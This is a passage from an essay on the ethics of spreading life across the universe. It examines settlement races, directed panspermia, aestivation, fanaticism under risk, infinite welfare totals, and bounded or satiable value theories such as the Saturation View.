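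Only the argument from unused resources favours spreading life without limit. According to this argument, it is a waste to let stars shine on empty planets for billions of years, which assumes that there is something better to do with the energy. That is always true for someone with an insatiable goal, but not for someone who already has enough. The argument therefore applies only to maximisers and to people like Mautner who think that more living matter is always better. It also doesn't settle when to use the resources, and delaying would lose little compared with failing altogether.

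### How a race changes the settlers

Even people who favour maximal spread might not like the settlers who achieve it. Suppose two groups spread from star to star in hops of 20 light-years at half the speed of light, so that each hop takes 40 years of travel. One group spends 500 years at each star to build a good society before it launches the next ships. The other spends only 100 years. The patient group needs 540 years for each hop and the hasty group needs 140, so across 100,000 light-years the patient settlers take 2.7 million years and the hasty ones take 700,000. Outside the first few systems, the hasty group reaches almost every star first.

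The process then repeats among the hasty settlers. If a few of them cut their stay to 90 years, their descendants will finish the journey 50,000 years ahead of the rest. After thousands of hops, the people at the frontier are those whose ancestors left soonest at every stage, whatever the founders intended. Any trait that delays a launch tends to disappear there. Such traits could include music, long childhoods, or a habit of checking whether a planet already has life.

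In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson uses the selection effect to predict how long colonists stay at each stop, how many "seeds" they launch and how fast those seeds fly. His model needs only weak assumptions about technology and does not require knowing what the colonists originally wanted. The "commons" in the title are the resources along the way. Settlers gain no advantage in the race by leaving some for those behind them, so the winners are those who burn whatever helps the next launch.

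In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries more generally about what competition could eliminate. Humour, love, games and art take time and resources, and they may not help anyone compete once there are more efficient ways to signal ability or form alliances. If people ran as software, they could replace parts of their own minds with more efficient modules. The most successful competitors might then be complex, intelligent systems with no experiences. Such a future would meet the goal of spreading intelligence while completely failing to spread consciousness.

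Mautner uses the same logic to support his ethics. He says that species that seek to propagate life will survive and others will perish, so we must always teach people to propagate life. But selection at a frontier favours whoever propagates fastest, and the fastest might be the robots he wants to exclude. The argument also shows only which values would last, not that they are good.

One of the two main ways to resist is for the settlers to plan ahead. People who love art can settle quickly now and make art later, knowing that territory lost at the start is lost for good. Carl Shulman has argued along these lines that spreading happiness to the stars should be little harder than just spreading. Light speed also limits how much anyone can gain by sacrificing everything else for speed. Over 100,000 light-years, a group travelling at 99% of the speed of light arrives only about a thousand years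 before one travelling at 98%. This reply works best if settlers can pass their values on intact through every stage of the race, and humans have never been good at doing that.

The other way is to coordinate. Bostrom suggests a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could stop competition among its members from destroying what they value. It would have to exist before the ships left, because nobody can recall a fleet with a head start of thousands of years. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper about why we see no aliens, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that decisions made before launch could hold even after colonies lose touch, especially if the settlers build in ways to enforce them. They admit that a single unusual group is enough to break any pattern that relies on everyone behaving alike. A civilisation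 that wants to spread only far enough to satisfy its goals has this problem too, since it may stop at a few hundred systems and find that somebody else has taken the rest.

### Seeding other worlds

Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of lifeless worlds with microbes, could spread life without sending people to other stars. Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg assess it in *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025). According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, they consider a 1 kg capsule of freeze-dried bacterial spores enough. Some dried and frozen bacteria can survive a radiation dose equal to hundreds of millions of years of background radiation on Earth. Soryl and Sandberg also suggest that genetic modification could speed up evolution on the target planet about a thousandfold. Sandberg writes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that small countries or rich individuals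 may soon be able to afford such a mission.

They judge the proposal by two views near opposite ends of the moral range. Under biocentrism, life is valuable in itself, so we are obliged to seed other worlds if we can. Under welfarism, only how living things feel matters, so bacteria have no value of their own, and the value of seeding depends on what they evolve into. Each author leans towards one of the views, but they agree that there should be a moratorium until people know how to seed worlds without risking astronomical amounts of suffering.

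The welfarist's fear comes from arithmetic. In a stable population, each pair of animals leaves on average two young that survive to reproduce. If a pair has 10,000 young, the other 9,998 die before reproducing, often from hunger, disease or a predator. Suppose that each survivor has a welfare of 100 and each early death counts as −0.05. The family's total is then about −300. If each early death counts as only −0.01, the total is about +100. The break-even point is about −0.02, and nobody can measure welfare precisely enough to say whether real animals fall above or below it. Nor can anyone say whether a newly hatched fish feels anything.

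O'Brien (2022) argues more confidently, in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, that we have strong reasons to expect a mission's value to be negative if sentient animals evolve, partly because research has found a huge amount of suffering among wild animals on Earth. Biomass can't be negative, so on Mautner's measure a planet full of starving animals is a success, and twice as many would be twice as good. The measure gives the right answer only if life is nearly always worth living or if feelings don't matter.

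Ordinary settlement could multiply suffering too. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, considers terraformed planets, seeded planets and simulated ecosystems whose digital animals might be sentient. He notes that settlers could spread nature for purely practical reasons, since a thicker atmosphere on Mars would shield people from cosmic rays and reduce the need for pressure suits, and a self-sustaining colony would save the cost of shipping supplies. Settlers could still choose to grow plants without animals, or look after the animals they bring, but people who launch a capsule of bacteria towards a distant star give up that control for billions of years.

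The Centauri Dreams article sets these concerns aside, arguing that every kind of life involves suffering and yet we choose to live. Most people who can choose do choose to live, but they are not a representative sample of everything that has ever been born. The article also predicts that telescopes will find that life is already widespread, in which case it says we should leave other ecosystems alone.

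The longer we wait, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. Soryl and Sandberg put the loss at three galaxies a year, which together contain about a billion potentially habitable planets, and Sandberg warns that we can't wait too long. But if about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, a thousand-year moratorium would lose less than one six-millionth of them. Even a committed biocentrist could accept that loss in return for a slightly better chance that the seeds grow.

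### Securing resources and waiting

A maximiser might want to wait far longer than a thousand years. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should expand quickly, secure its resources and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Their argument matters to anyone who wants as many happy digital minds as possible, because running those minds takes computation.

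Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information while releasing the heat into surroundings at temperature T costs at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Engineers can in principle avoid most of this cost by making computations reversible. But correcting errors and clearing memory still require some erasure, so a civilisation with finite energy can do only a finite amount of it.

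The coldest place to release heat on a large scale will eventually be the background radiation left over from the early universe. It is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and at that temperature one joule can erase about 4 × 10^22 bits. As space expands, the radiation cools to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees in some 1.4 trillion years. The same joule can then erase about 4 × 10^52 bits, 10^30 times as many. If there were no minimum temperature, a maximiser would always do better by waiting longer and so would never use anything.

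On these figures, a civilisation that saved the mass-energy of the Earth alone until the end could power more computation with it than by burning the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain to be smaller, because below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, which the universe should reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects limit error correction more than heat does. Waiting only until then would still let each joule power about 270 million times as much computation as it does now.

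Starlight is also a minor loss if a civilisation can convert mass directly into energy, because a typical star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime. The greater loss is matter that drifts out of reach. Colonists would first have to travel out to collect it. Allowing for this, Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could bring home about 8% of the mass it can reach, or some 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, if it can travel at the speed of light and use any kind of matter as fuel. It would spread very widely to do this but leave little or no life in the places it visited, which a person whose goal was an inhabited universe would see as a failure.

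Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. They argue that a civilisation erasing bits uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature. Landauer's formula suggests an advantage to waiting only if the civilisation has to release its waste heat into the background radiation.

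Today it has other options. If it controls a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine between them and use the work to move the disorder from its memory into the cold object. It can keep doing this until the two are at the same temperature. If S is the current entropy of everything under its control, in suitable units, and S_max is the most that those things could have with the same energy, the number of bits it can erase is

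N = (S_max − S)/ln 2.

The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in this formula, so the civilisation loses nothing by starting now. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all accessible matter and used up every difference within it. After that, their model gives the same result as the original paper, and waiting for colder surroundings is beneficial.

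I think this criticism defeats the case for sleeping through the present era, but it strengthens the case for seizing territory. A civilisation could build containers around empty space and use the radiation trapped inside as another place to put disorder, so even cold, inert matter would be worth having for the walls. Bennett and colleagues call this an extra incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, and note that it applies equally to a civilisation that wants to make galaxy-sized works of art. They also assume reversible engines, so a civilisation that burned its resources carelessly would still lose computation that a patient one could have had. Accelerationists therefore cannot assume that using energy faster produces more intelligence in the end.

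## Unlimited value under risk and in an infinite universe

Bostrom remarked in 2025 that an agent whose value is proportional to its resources would stake the world on a 50% chance of doubling it. At exactly 50%, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so the agent is indifferent, and at better odds it would accept. A person whose goals are nearly met would refuse the bet, because she would lose far more value by losing everything than she could gain by doubling her resources.

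### The doubling bet

Suppose a civilisation can take a bet with a 60% chance of doubling what it has and a 40% chance of losing everything. If it wins, it may bet again.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Size if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 27,000 | 1,048,576 | 38 |

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Under expected value theory, the best option is always the one with the highest expected value, so the civilisation should take the twentieth bet for the same reason as the first. After twenty bets, all of the expected value comes from the one case in 27,000 in which the civilisation wins every time.

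The common defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many bets, fails here because a civilisation that loses once can't play again. A better defence is to imagine a million separate civilisations that each play 20 rounds. About 37 survive, each about a million times its original size, so together they have about 38 million civilisations' worth of welfare, compared with one million if nobody had played. Someone who adds up welfare wherever it occurs should prefer this result. But in the original case there is only one civilisation, and if it fails, no survivors elsewhere make up for the loss. Expected value theory treats a possible gain like a share of an actual one, and an opponent of the bet denies that the two are alike.

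If the civilisation could stake only a fifth of its resources each time, it would usually do much better. A typical run of 12 wins and 8 losses would leave it with about 1.5 times what it started with. But its expected value would be only 2.2 times the starting amount, so a maximiser would still stake everything. If the offer never ran out, the maximiser would never have a reason to stop, because one more round always raises the expected value. Yet a civilisation that accepted every round would be certain to lose everything eventually.

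### Ten times the good at 0.999 of the probability

The doubling bet is a mild case of fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any finite value v and any probability p above zero, there is some finite value V so great that a chance p of V, with zero otherwise, is better than v for certain. Zero is only a baseline here, so both options could include billions of happy people whom the choice does not affect.

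Most people recoil from this. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that, by common sense, no prize could justify staking common-sense utopia on a 0.1% chance of winning it. In a more extreme example from Forethought, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss is worse, on the total view, than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering and a 0.00001% chance of something good enough.

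One strong argument for fanaticism, however, does not assume expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so each seems well worth making. After about 700 swaps, the chance has fallen to a half. After 50,000, the man has a less than one in 10^21 chance of living 10^50,000 more years, and he dies that night.

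Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. By "reckless" they mean almost the same as "fanatical". A timid theory implies that sometimes no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight". A non-transitive theory denies that "better than" is transitive, the assumption that Temkin and Rachels questioned in the Mere Addition Paradox.

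The proof is that if a theory is not timid, the devil can always find a payoff great enough to make the next swap an improvement, and a finite number of swaps can bring the probability as low as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Someone could choose timidity as the least bad option. Beckstead and Thomas reply that timidity makes choices depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of creating a billion happy lives, and another has a 0.01% chance of creating a thousand. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that, whichever plan we choose, a thousand people will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first plan would succeed. Counting everyone, the first plan gives a 10% chance of just over a billion people, and the second gives a 10.01% chance of a thousand.

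If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, the first plan is still better. But the choice now has the same form as the devil's offer, since 10% is 0.999 of 10.01%. So anyone who refuses one of the devil's swaps must sometimes let people in another galaxy reverse an obvious choice here. Treating the distant galaxy as irrelevant applies to gambles the same principle of separability that supports the total view.

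In Wilkinson's version, which involves ancient Egypt, a safe option saves one life and a risky option has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. Suppose our uncertainty about how much welfare ancient Egypt contained follows a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, with a spread of at least a million lives' worth. Saving one person for certain then hardly changes the chance of reaching any given total of welfare. If the risky option could save enough lives, it is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals.

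By a widely accepted principle called stochastic dominance, the risky option is therefore better. An opponent of fanaticism who would choose the safe option if she knew Egypt's welfare must choose the risky one because she is uncertain about it. Wilkinson admits that historians may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a wide distribution, but it is harder to be confident about everything that has ever happened in the universe.

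Wilkinson also argues that one of two things follows if saving a life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of any benefit, however great. If some benefit at those odds is better than curing a headache for certain, then multiplying all the stakes by the same amount can change how the options rank. If no benefit at those odds is better than even the slightest certain one, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical benefit at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher.

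Wilkinson finds both results absurd, but he assumes the total view. Someone who thinks value itself levels off can accept that scale matters.

### The St Petersburg game

Fanaticism has its own trouble with a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the prize is two happy lives, on the second it is four, and on the nth it is 2^n. The expected number of lives is

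(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that infinity is not the right value for the game either. They imagine that Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, plays for money. A version that stops paying after n tosses is worth n dollars to her, and the full game is better than any such version, so the full game is worth more than any finite sum. But the game is sure to pay a finite sum, so anything Lin values above every finite sum, such as true love, is sure to be better than her winnings. Every price is therefore either too low or too high, and none is fair.

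This makes Lin easy to exploit. Suppose she owns a ticket for one game, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for another game, with its own coin. The trip costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so she goes. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own game is still undecided, so her ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer, as she would have whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

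According to Russell and Isaacs, Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or infinite list of possibilities, exactly one of which will happen. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility, it is at least as good overall. Given any result of the stranger's game, Lin prefers her own ticket, and given any result of her own game, she prefers the stranger's.

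Standard decision theory includes the same principle for finite lists. One of the main arguments for it is that people who violate it can choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another available plan. Lin could avoid this trap by foreseeing that she will change her mind. But Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which someone who plans ahead like this pays $50 to avoid learning how her own game turned out. The problem comes from finite values that have no upper limit. Russell and Isaacs stress that infinite values are not to blame, since their principle allows them.

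Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics have a similar problem even if they reject expected value theory. For any fanatical theory, we can construct a game like St Petersburg. Fanatics must then either rank the game above all its possible results, or deny that one option is at least as good as another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well.

The St Petersburg game also raises a problem for one of the main supports for fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) considers three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives. All three depend on a St Petersburg series of coin tosses that first lands heads on toss n, and two also depend on a bonus coin.

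| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2^n | 2^n |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2^n − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2^n − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2^n | 2 × 2^n |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. W gives one more life at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X, and by the same reasoning W is better than Y. If what happens in one galaxy is irrelevant to what is best in another, then W in both galaxies must be better than X in one and Y in the other. But X and Y together always produce twice as many lives as W (last row), so the two arrangements always have the same total. If only the number of happy lives matters, neither can be better.

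Separability for gambles therefore conflicts with stochastic dominance, so the argument from distant galaxies can't rely on unrestricted separability. A defender can limit separability to gambles with finitely many possible results, which is enough for the case of the two plans. Russell agrees that restricted versions can support fanaticism when combined with some stronger assumptions, but he finds all the consistent positions very strange and does not know which is right. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers Russell's objections and maintains that the argument's premises are defensible. Supporters of the total view still have to explain why unaffected people are irrelevant to some gambles but not to others.

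### What each way out costs

A supporter of unlimited value can accept fanaticism. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will save one person from malaria or to research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson holds that funding the research is better, even if the chance is one in 10^100.

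It is often sensible to give something up for a small chance of preventing serious harm. Russell describes a woman who misses her mother's birthday because her cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Wilkinson adds that people are bad at judging how much small probabilities matter. For example, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. These points weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't help Lin, whose problem is that her preferences conflict.

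Another response is to ignore tiny probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The obvious version treats any outcome whose probability is below some threshold as impossible, but the result then depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold are no better than one life with a probability just above it.

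Using a threshold also leads to inconsistent choices in the doubling bet. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 would agree to 18 rounds in advance but refuse 19. If the devil offered the rounds one at a time, she would accept every one, because the next win is always 60% likely.

People can also give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a chance p of a prize with utility u, and nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u, where the function r expresses an attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², a 60% chance gets a weight of 0.36. A 60% chance of doubling the world, and otherwise losing it, is then worth only 0.72 times as much as keeping it, so a civilisation should refuse. It should accept the same chance of tripling the world, which is worth 1.08 times as much as keeping it. A one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but the gamble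 is still worthwhile if the prize is more than a trillion times as valuable as the existing world. The theory also violates the ordinary Sure Thing Principle, so its followers can fall into traps like Lin's even without an infinite game.

Making each extra life count for less doesn't help either, unless total value has an upper limit. Suppose value is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people, so ten billion people have a value of 10. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast but finite population (anything over 10^10,000,000 people), with one person otherwise, is then better than having ten billion for certain.

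The remaining option is to put a ceiling on value. No prize can then make up for a small enough probability of winning it, and the St Petersburg game has a finite expected value. But a ceiling makes a theory timid, meaning that it sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Its ranking of our options can then also depend on how much value there is in distant galaxies that our choices don't affect.

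### A limited universe and uncertain physics

A maximiser might reply that nobody can offer an unlimited prize. If at most 10^46 people can ever live, which is Newberry's highest estimate, the St Petersburg game has to end after 152 tosses. Its expected value is then only about 150 lives, and Lin's paradox disappears.

The gambles that remain are still extreme. A civilisation that had filled one galaxy could double in size 34 times before it ran out of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, its chance of winning all 34 would be about one in 35 million, yet maximising expected value would require it to keep betting to the end. According to Russell, Bostrom's most conservative figures imply that cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^24 does more good than saving a hundred thousand people directly, even though the cut would almost certainly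 make no difference.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks how much the case for focusing on the far future depends on chances like these. He allows that any influence we have now may fade over time, and compares a future in which humanity keeps settling space with one in which it stays on Earth. The case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

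The limit is also uncertain. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation could do infinitely many computations with finite energy if it hibernated for longer and longer periods. This would require a universe with no minimum temperature. Wilkinson notes that Sandberg thinks our universe has the wrong structure for Dyson's plan, but a maximiser could not rule the plan out on that basis alone.

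Suppose a planner who wants to maximise the expected number of future lives gives a one-in-a-billion chance to physics that would allow 10^100 lives. Her expected number is then about 10^91, and the 10^46 lives she thinks are actually possible hardly affect it. She should therefore base nearly all her planning on a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. She could avoid this if her confidence in larger universes always fell faster than their capacity grew, but the evidence does not obviously require that.

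The problem is worse if infinite goods are possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite good to the certainty of any finite good. For example, a fanatic should prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily for ever to a guaranteed century of happy life. Fanaticism implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite number of happy years is better than the century, and the same chance of living happily for ever is at least as good as that.

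### When the total is already infinite

Space may be infinite, as far as cosmologists can tell. If happy people exist throughout it, the universe already contains infinite total welfare. Adding or killing any finite number of happy people would not change that total, so the goal of maximising it would give a finite agent no reason to choose one action over another.

The ordinary sum also fails to distinguish between whole worlds. Forethought compares infinitely many people at welfare 2 with infinitely many at welfare 1. The first world seems better, but both totals are infinite. If a world has infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −1, its total is undefined because the sum depends on the order in which we add the welfare levels.

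Even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite total of happiness makes the expected total infinite whatever anyone does, so doubting that the universe is infinite doesn't solve the problem. A cumulative population target has a similar difficulty. If there are infinitely many people elsewhere, the universe passed 100 trillion people long ago, so the target has to count only humans and their descendants.

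The simplest repair is to add up only the differences between options. If saving somebody's life adds 50 units of welfare and changes nothing else, it is better than not saving them by 50 units, however much welfare there is elsewhere. This method is enough for most decisions if our actions can affect only a finite region for a finite time. It fails if two options differ in infinitely many places, as they might if life can last forever.

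### Expansionism and hyperreal totals

Expansionism compares infinite worlds by their total welfare within a finite region as that region grows. For example, two worlds might each have an endless row of planets with one person on each planet. Everyone has welfare 2 in the first world and welfare 1 in the second. The first 100 planets have totals of 200 and 100, the first 1,000 have 2,000 and 1,000, and the first world's total stays higher as the region grows, so it counts as better. Saving one person also counts again, because it raises the total in every region large enough to include her.

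However, the result depends on where people live. Suppose that infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have −1, living in a repeating pattern of two happy people followed by one unhappy person. Every three planets add 1 to the total. Now suppose that everyone's welfare rises by 0.1 and the same people live in a new pattern, with each happy person followed by two unhappy ones. There are infinitely many of both, so nobody is left over. Every three planets now add 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.7, so expansionism ranks the new world lower even though everyone is better off.

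Expansionism also leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. Suppose one world has more happy people within ten light-years, the other has more between ten and 100, the first has more again between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If the difference in each new region is big enough to reverse the overall lead, neither world stays ahead.

*Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows that two principles conflict when there are infinitely many people. One is that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, wherever people live. The other is that an option that is sure to turn out better is better. The conflict is a problem for many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value theory.

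The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of these infinite numbers and an endless future lasts ω centuries, a world that gains one unit of welfare every century has a total of ω, and a world that gains two has 2ω. Adding one unit to the first world raises its total to ω + 1, as it should. A 60% chance of ω is also better than a 50% chance, whereas with ordinary infinity both have the same expected value.

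This works best when the things being added have a natural order, as centuries do. People scattered through infinite space have no natural order, and adding up their welfare in a different order can give a different total. Some totals are unclear even with a fixed order. If welfare alternates between +1 and −1 each century, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The final total is 1 if ω is odd and 0 if it is even, and the facts about the world don't determine which. Without a further rule, this world is neither better nor worse than one with a total of a half.

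Hyperreal totals don't remove fanaticism either. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ω is worth ω divided by a trillion, which is still greater than any finite number. Adding up the St Petersburg game in the same way gives it a value of ω, so it should be better than a guaranteed outcome worth ω/2. But the game can only pay a finite amount, so the guaranteed outcome is always better than what the game pays. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no new kind of number can be a fair value for the game.

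## Goals that can be satisfied

A ceiling on value rules out fanaticism, and some goals have a ceiling that people can reach. If the goal is that nobody goes hungry, people meet it fully once everyone has enough to eat, and a bigger harvest doesn't further it. Other goals have a ceiling that people can approach but never reach. Further gains are always possible, but each is smaller than the one before.

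### Having enough

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished satiable principles, such as "meet everyone's basic needs", from insatiable ones, such as "maximise pleasure". He also noticed that the reasons behind many satiable principles weaken as the principles come closer to being met. The hungrier someone is, the stronger the reason to feed her. He thought this explained much of the appeal of equality, because people who object that some feast while others starve are usually troubled by the starvation rather than the gap.

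Harry Frankfurt defended a similar view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, but have only 40 units between them. If they share equally, each gets four units and they all die. Frankfurt concluded that what matters is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. Roger Crisp later tied the threshold for having enough to compassion, which we feel for people who are badly off but not for a rich man whose wine is slightly worse than his neighbour's. He suggested that 80 years of high-quality life is enough for anyone.

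One way to score such a goal is to add up how far each person falls short of the threshold and count the total as negative. If the threshold is 50, a person at 30 and another at 45 give a score of −25. If everybody has at least 50, the score is zero, which is the maximum. An empty universe also scores zero, so the goal gives no reason to keep humanity going. A trillion people at 90 with one person at 49 score lower than a village where everybody has exactly 50. In a large enough civilisation somebody will nearly always fall short, so a small one is more likely to meet the goal. A supporter could instead count the fraction of people who have enough, but then adding a thousand comfortable people could make up for one in misery.

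*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* treats sufficiency as a special case of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A prioritarian converts each person's welfare into moral value and adds up the results. Under sufficiency, this value stops rising at the threshold for having enough. The goal is satiable if the value at the threshold is zero. If it is positive, every extra person who has enough adds the same amount, which gives a reason to fill the universe with such people.

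### Choosing what is good enough

Michael Slote applied the idea of enough to choices, borrowing the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon. His *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) describes a man who sells his house for a satisfactory price without trying to get the highest one. Slote thought this could be reasonable, and that an act could likewise be morally right because its results were good enough, even if another act would have had better results. A satisficing civilisation could stay at home even if it agreed that settling a million stars would be better.

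Ben Bradley objected in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that every version of the theory permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose 100 units of value are good enough, and 150 will come about if an official does nothing. A rule that requires only 100 would let her press a button that destroys 50. Some satisficers reply that people may settle for less only when the better result would leave them worse off. Bradley argued that this does not solve the problem, because an official who would lose a little from the better result could still step in to stop it.

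A satisficer can add a separate rule against destroying what is good, but that rule then serves the purpose that satisficing was meant to serve. The theories in the rest of this section hold that value itself has a limit. If value is already close to that limit, a civilisation that stays at home loses almost nothing and needs no special permission to stop.

### A ceiling on total welfare

The simplest theory of this kind is bounded total utilitarianism. *Beyond Existential Risk* writes it as

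V = f(sum of welfare),

where f always rises but never passes some upper limit. One such function is f(x) = x/(x + 10^11), which reaches half of its maximum at a total of 100 billion. The table assumes that each person has one unit of welfare.

| People | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 9.1% |
| 10^11 | 50% |
| 10^12 | 90.9% |
| 10^14 | 99.90% |
| 2 × 10^14 | 99.95% |

Once there are 100 trillion people, doubling the population adds only 0.05 percentage points, and one more person adds about a millionth as much as the first person did. A planner with this goal would risk losing everyone for a chance to double the population only if that risk were below about one in 2,000, whereas someone with the total view would accept any risk below one in two.

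This theory changes only what people should do under risk. Because f always rises, the theory ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as the total view does. It therefore still implies the Repugnant Conclusion and still ranks a monoculture higher whenever the monoculture has more welfare.

The level of the ceiling also matters. If the constant were 10^20 instead of 10^11, a population of 100 trillion would have only a millionth of the maximum value, and doubling it would almost double its value, so the planner would behave like a maximiser. If the constant is 10^11, the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, at one unit each, account for half of the maximum. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a ceiling helps to make survival overwhelmingly important only within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most long futures to come close to it, and high enough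 that we are not close already.

### A ceiling on the value of numbers

Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) discussed variable-value views, which put the ceiling on the value of numbers. In the simplest version,

V = average welfare × g(n),

where n is the number of people and g rises ever more slowly towards a limit. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* sums this up as the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Hurka also described a more general version, which applies a further function to the average.

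Let g(n) be n/(n + 10^11). Ten billion people at welfare 100 then have a value of about 9.1. No population at welfare 1 can have a value above 1, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Bounded total utilitarianism would prefer 1.1 trillion people at welfare 1 to the ten billion at 100, because their total welfare is higher.

With this choice of g, however, an extra person makes the world better only if her welfare is above the current value of V. If there are ten billion people at 100, adding someone with a mildly good life at 5 makes the world worse. If there are 100 trillion people at 100, the threshold rises to 99.9, and adding ten people at 50 is worse than adding one person at −100, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. Only the number of people and their average welfare matter on a variable-value view, so the variety of their lives doesn't count.

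### The Saturation View

In April 2026, MacAskill published the Saturation View, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It puts a separate ceiling on each kind of experience. Forethought's draft compares the possible kinds of experience to the colours on a dark wheel beneath an array of small lamps.

The theory starts from a landscape of every possible kind of experience, where similar kinds lie close together. An experience's kind doesn't depend on how good it feels, so two bike rides could be of the same kind even if one was more enjoyable. Each good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, to its own place on the landscape and to the places nearby.

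A concave function then turns the intensity at each place into illumination. As the current increases, the place gets brighter, but by less and less, and it never passes a certain brightness. The value of a world is the sum of the illumination over the whole landscape. By default, MacAskill puts bad experiences through the same steps separately and subtracts the result:

V = Σ φ(I⁺) − Σ φ(I⁻).

Here I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience in a region, φ is the concave function, and each sum runs over all regions. The full version uses a continuous landscape and can weight some regions more than others.

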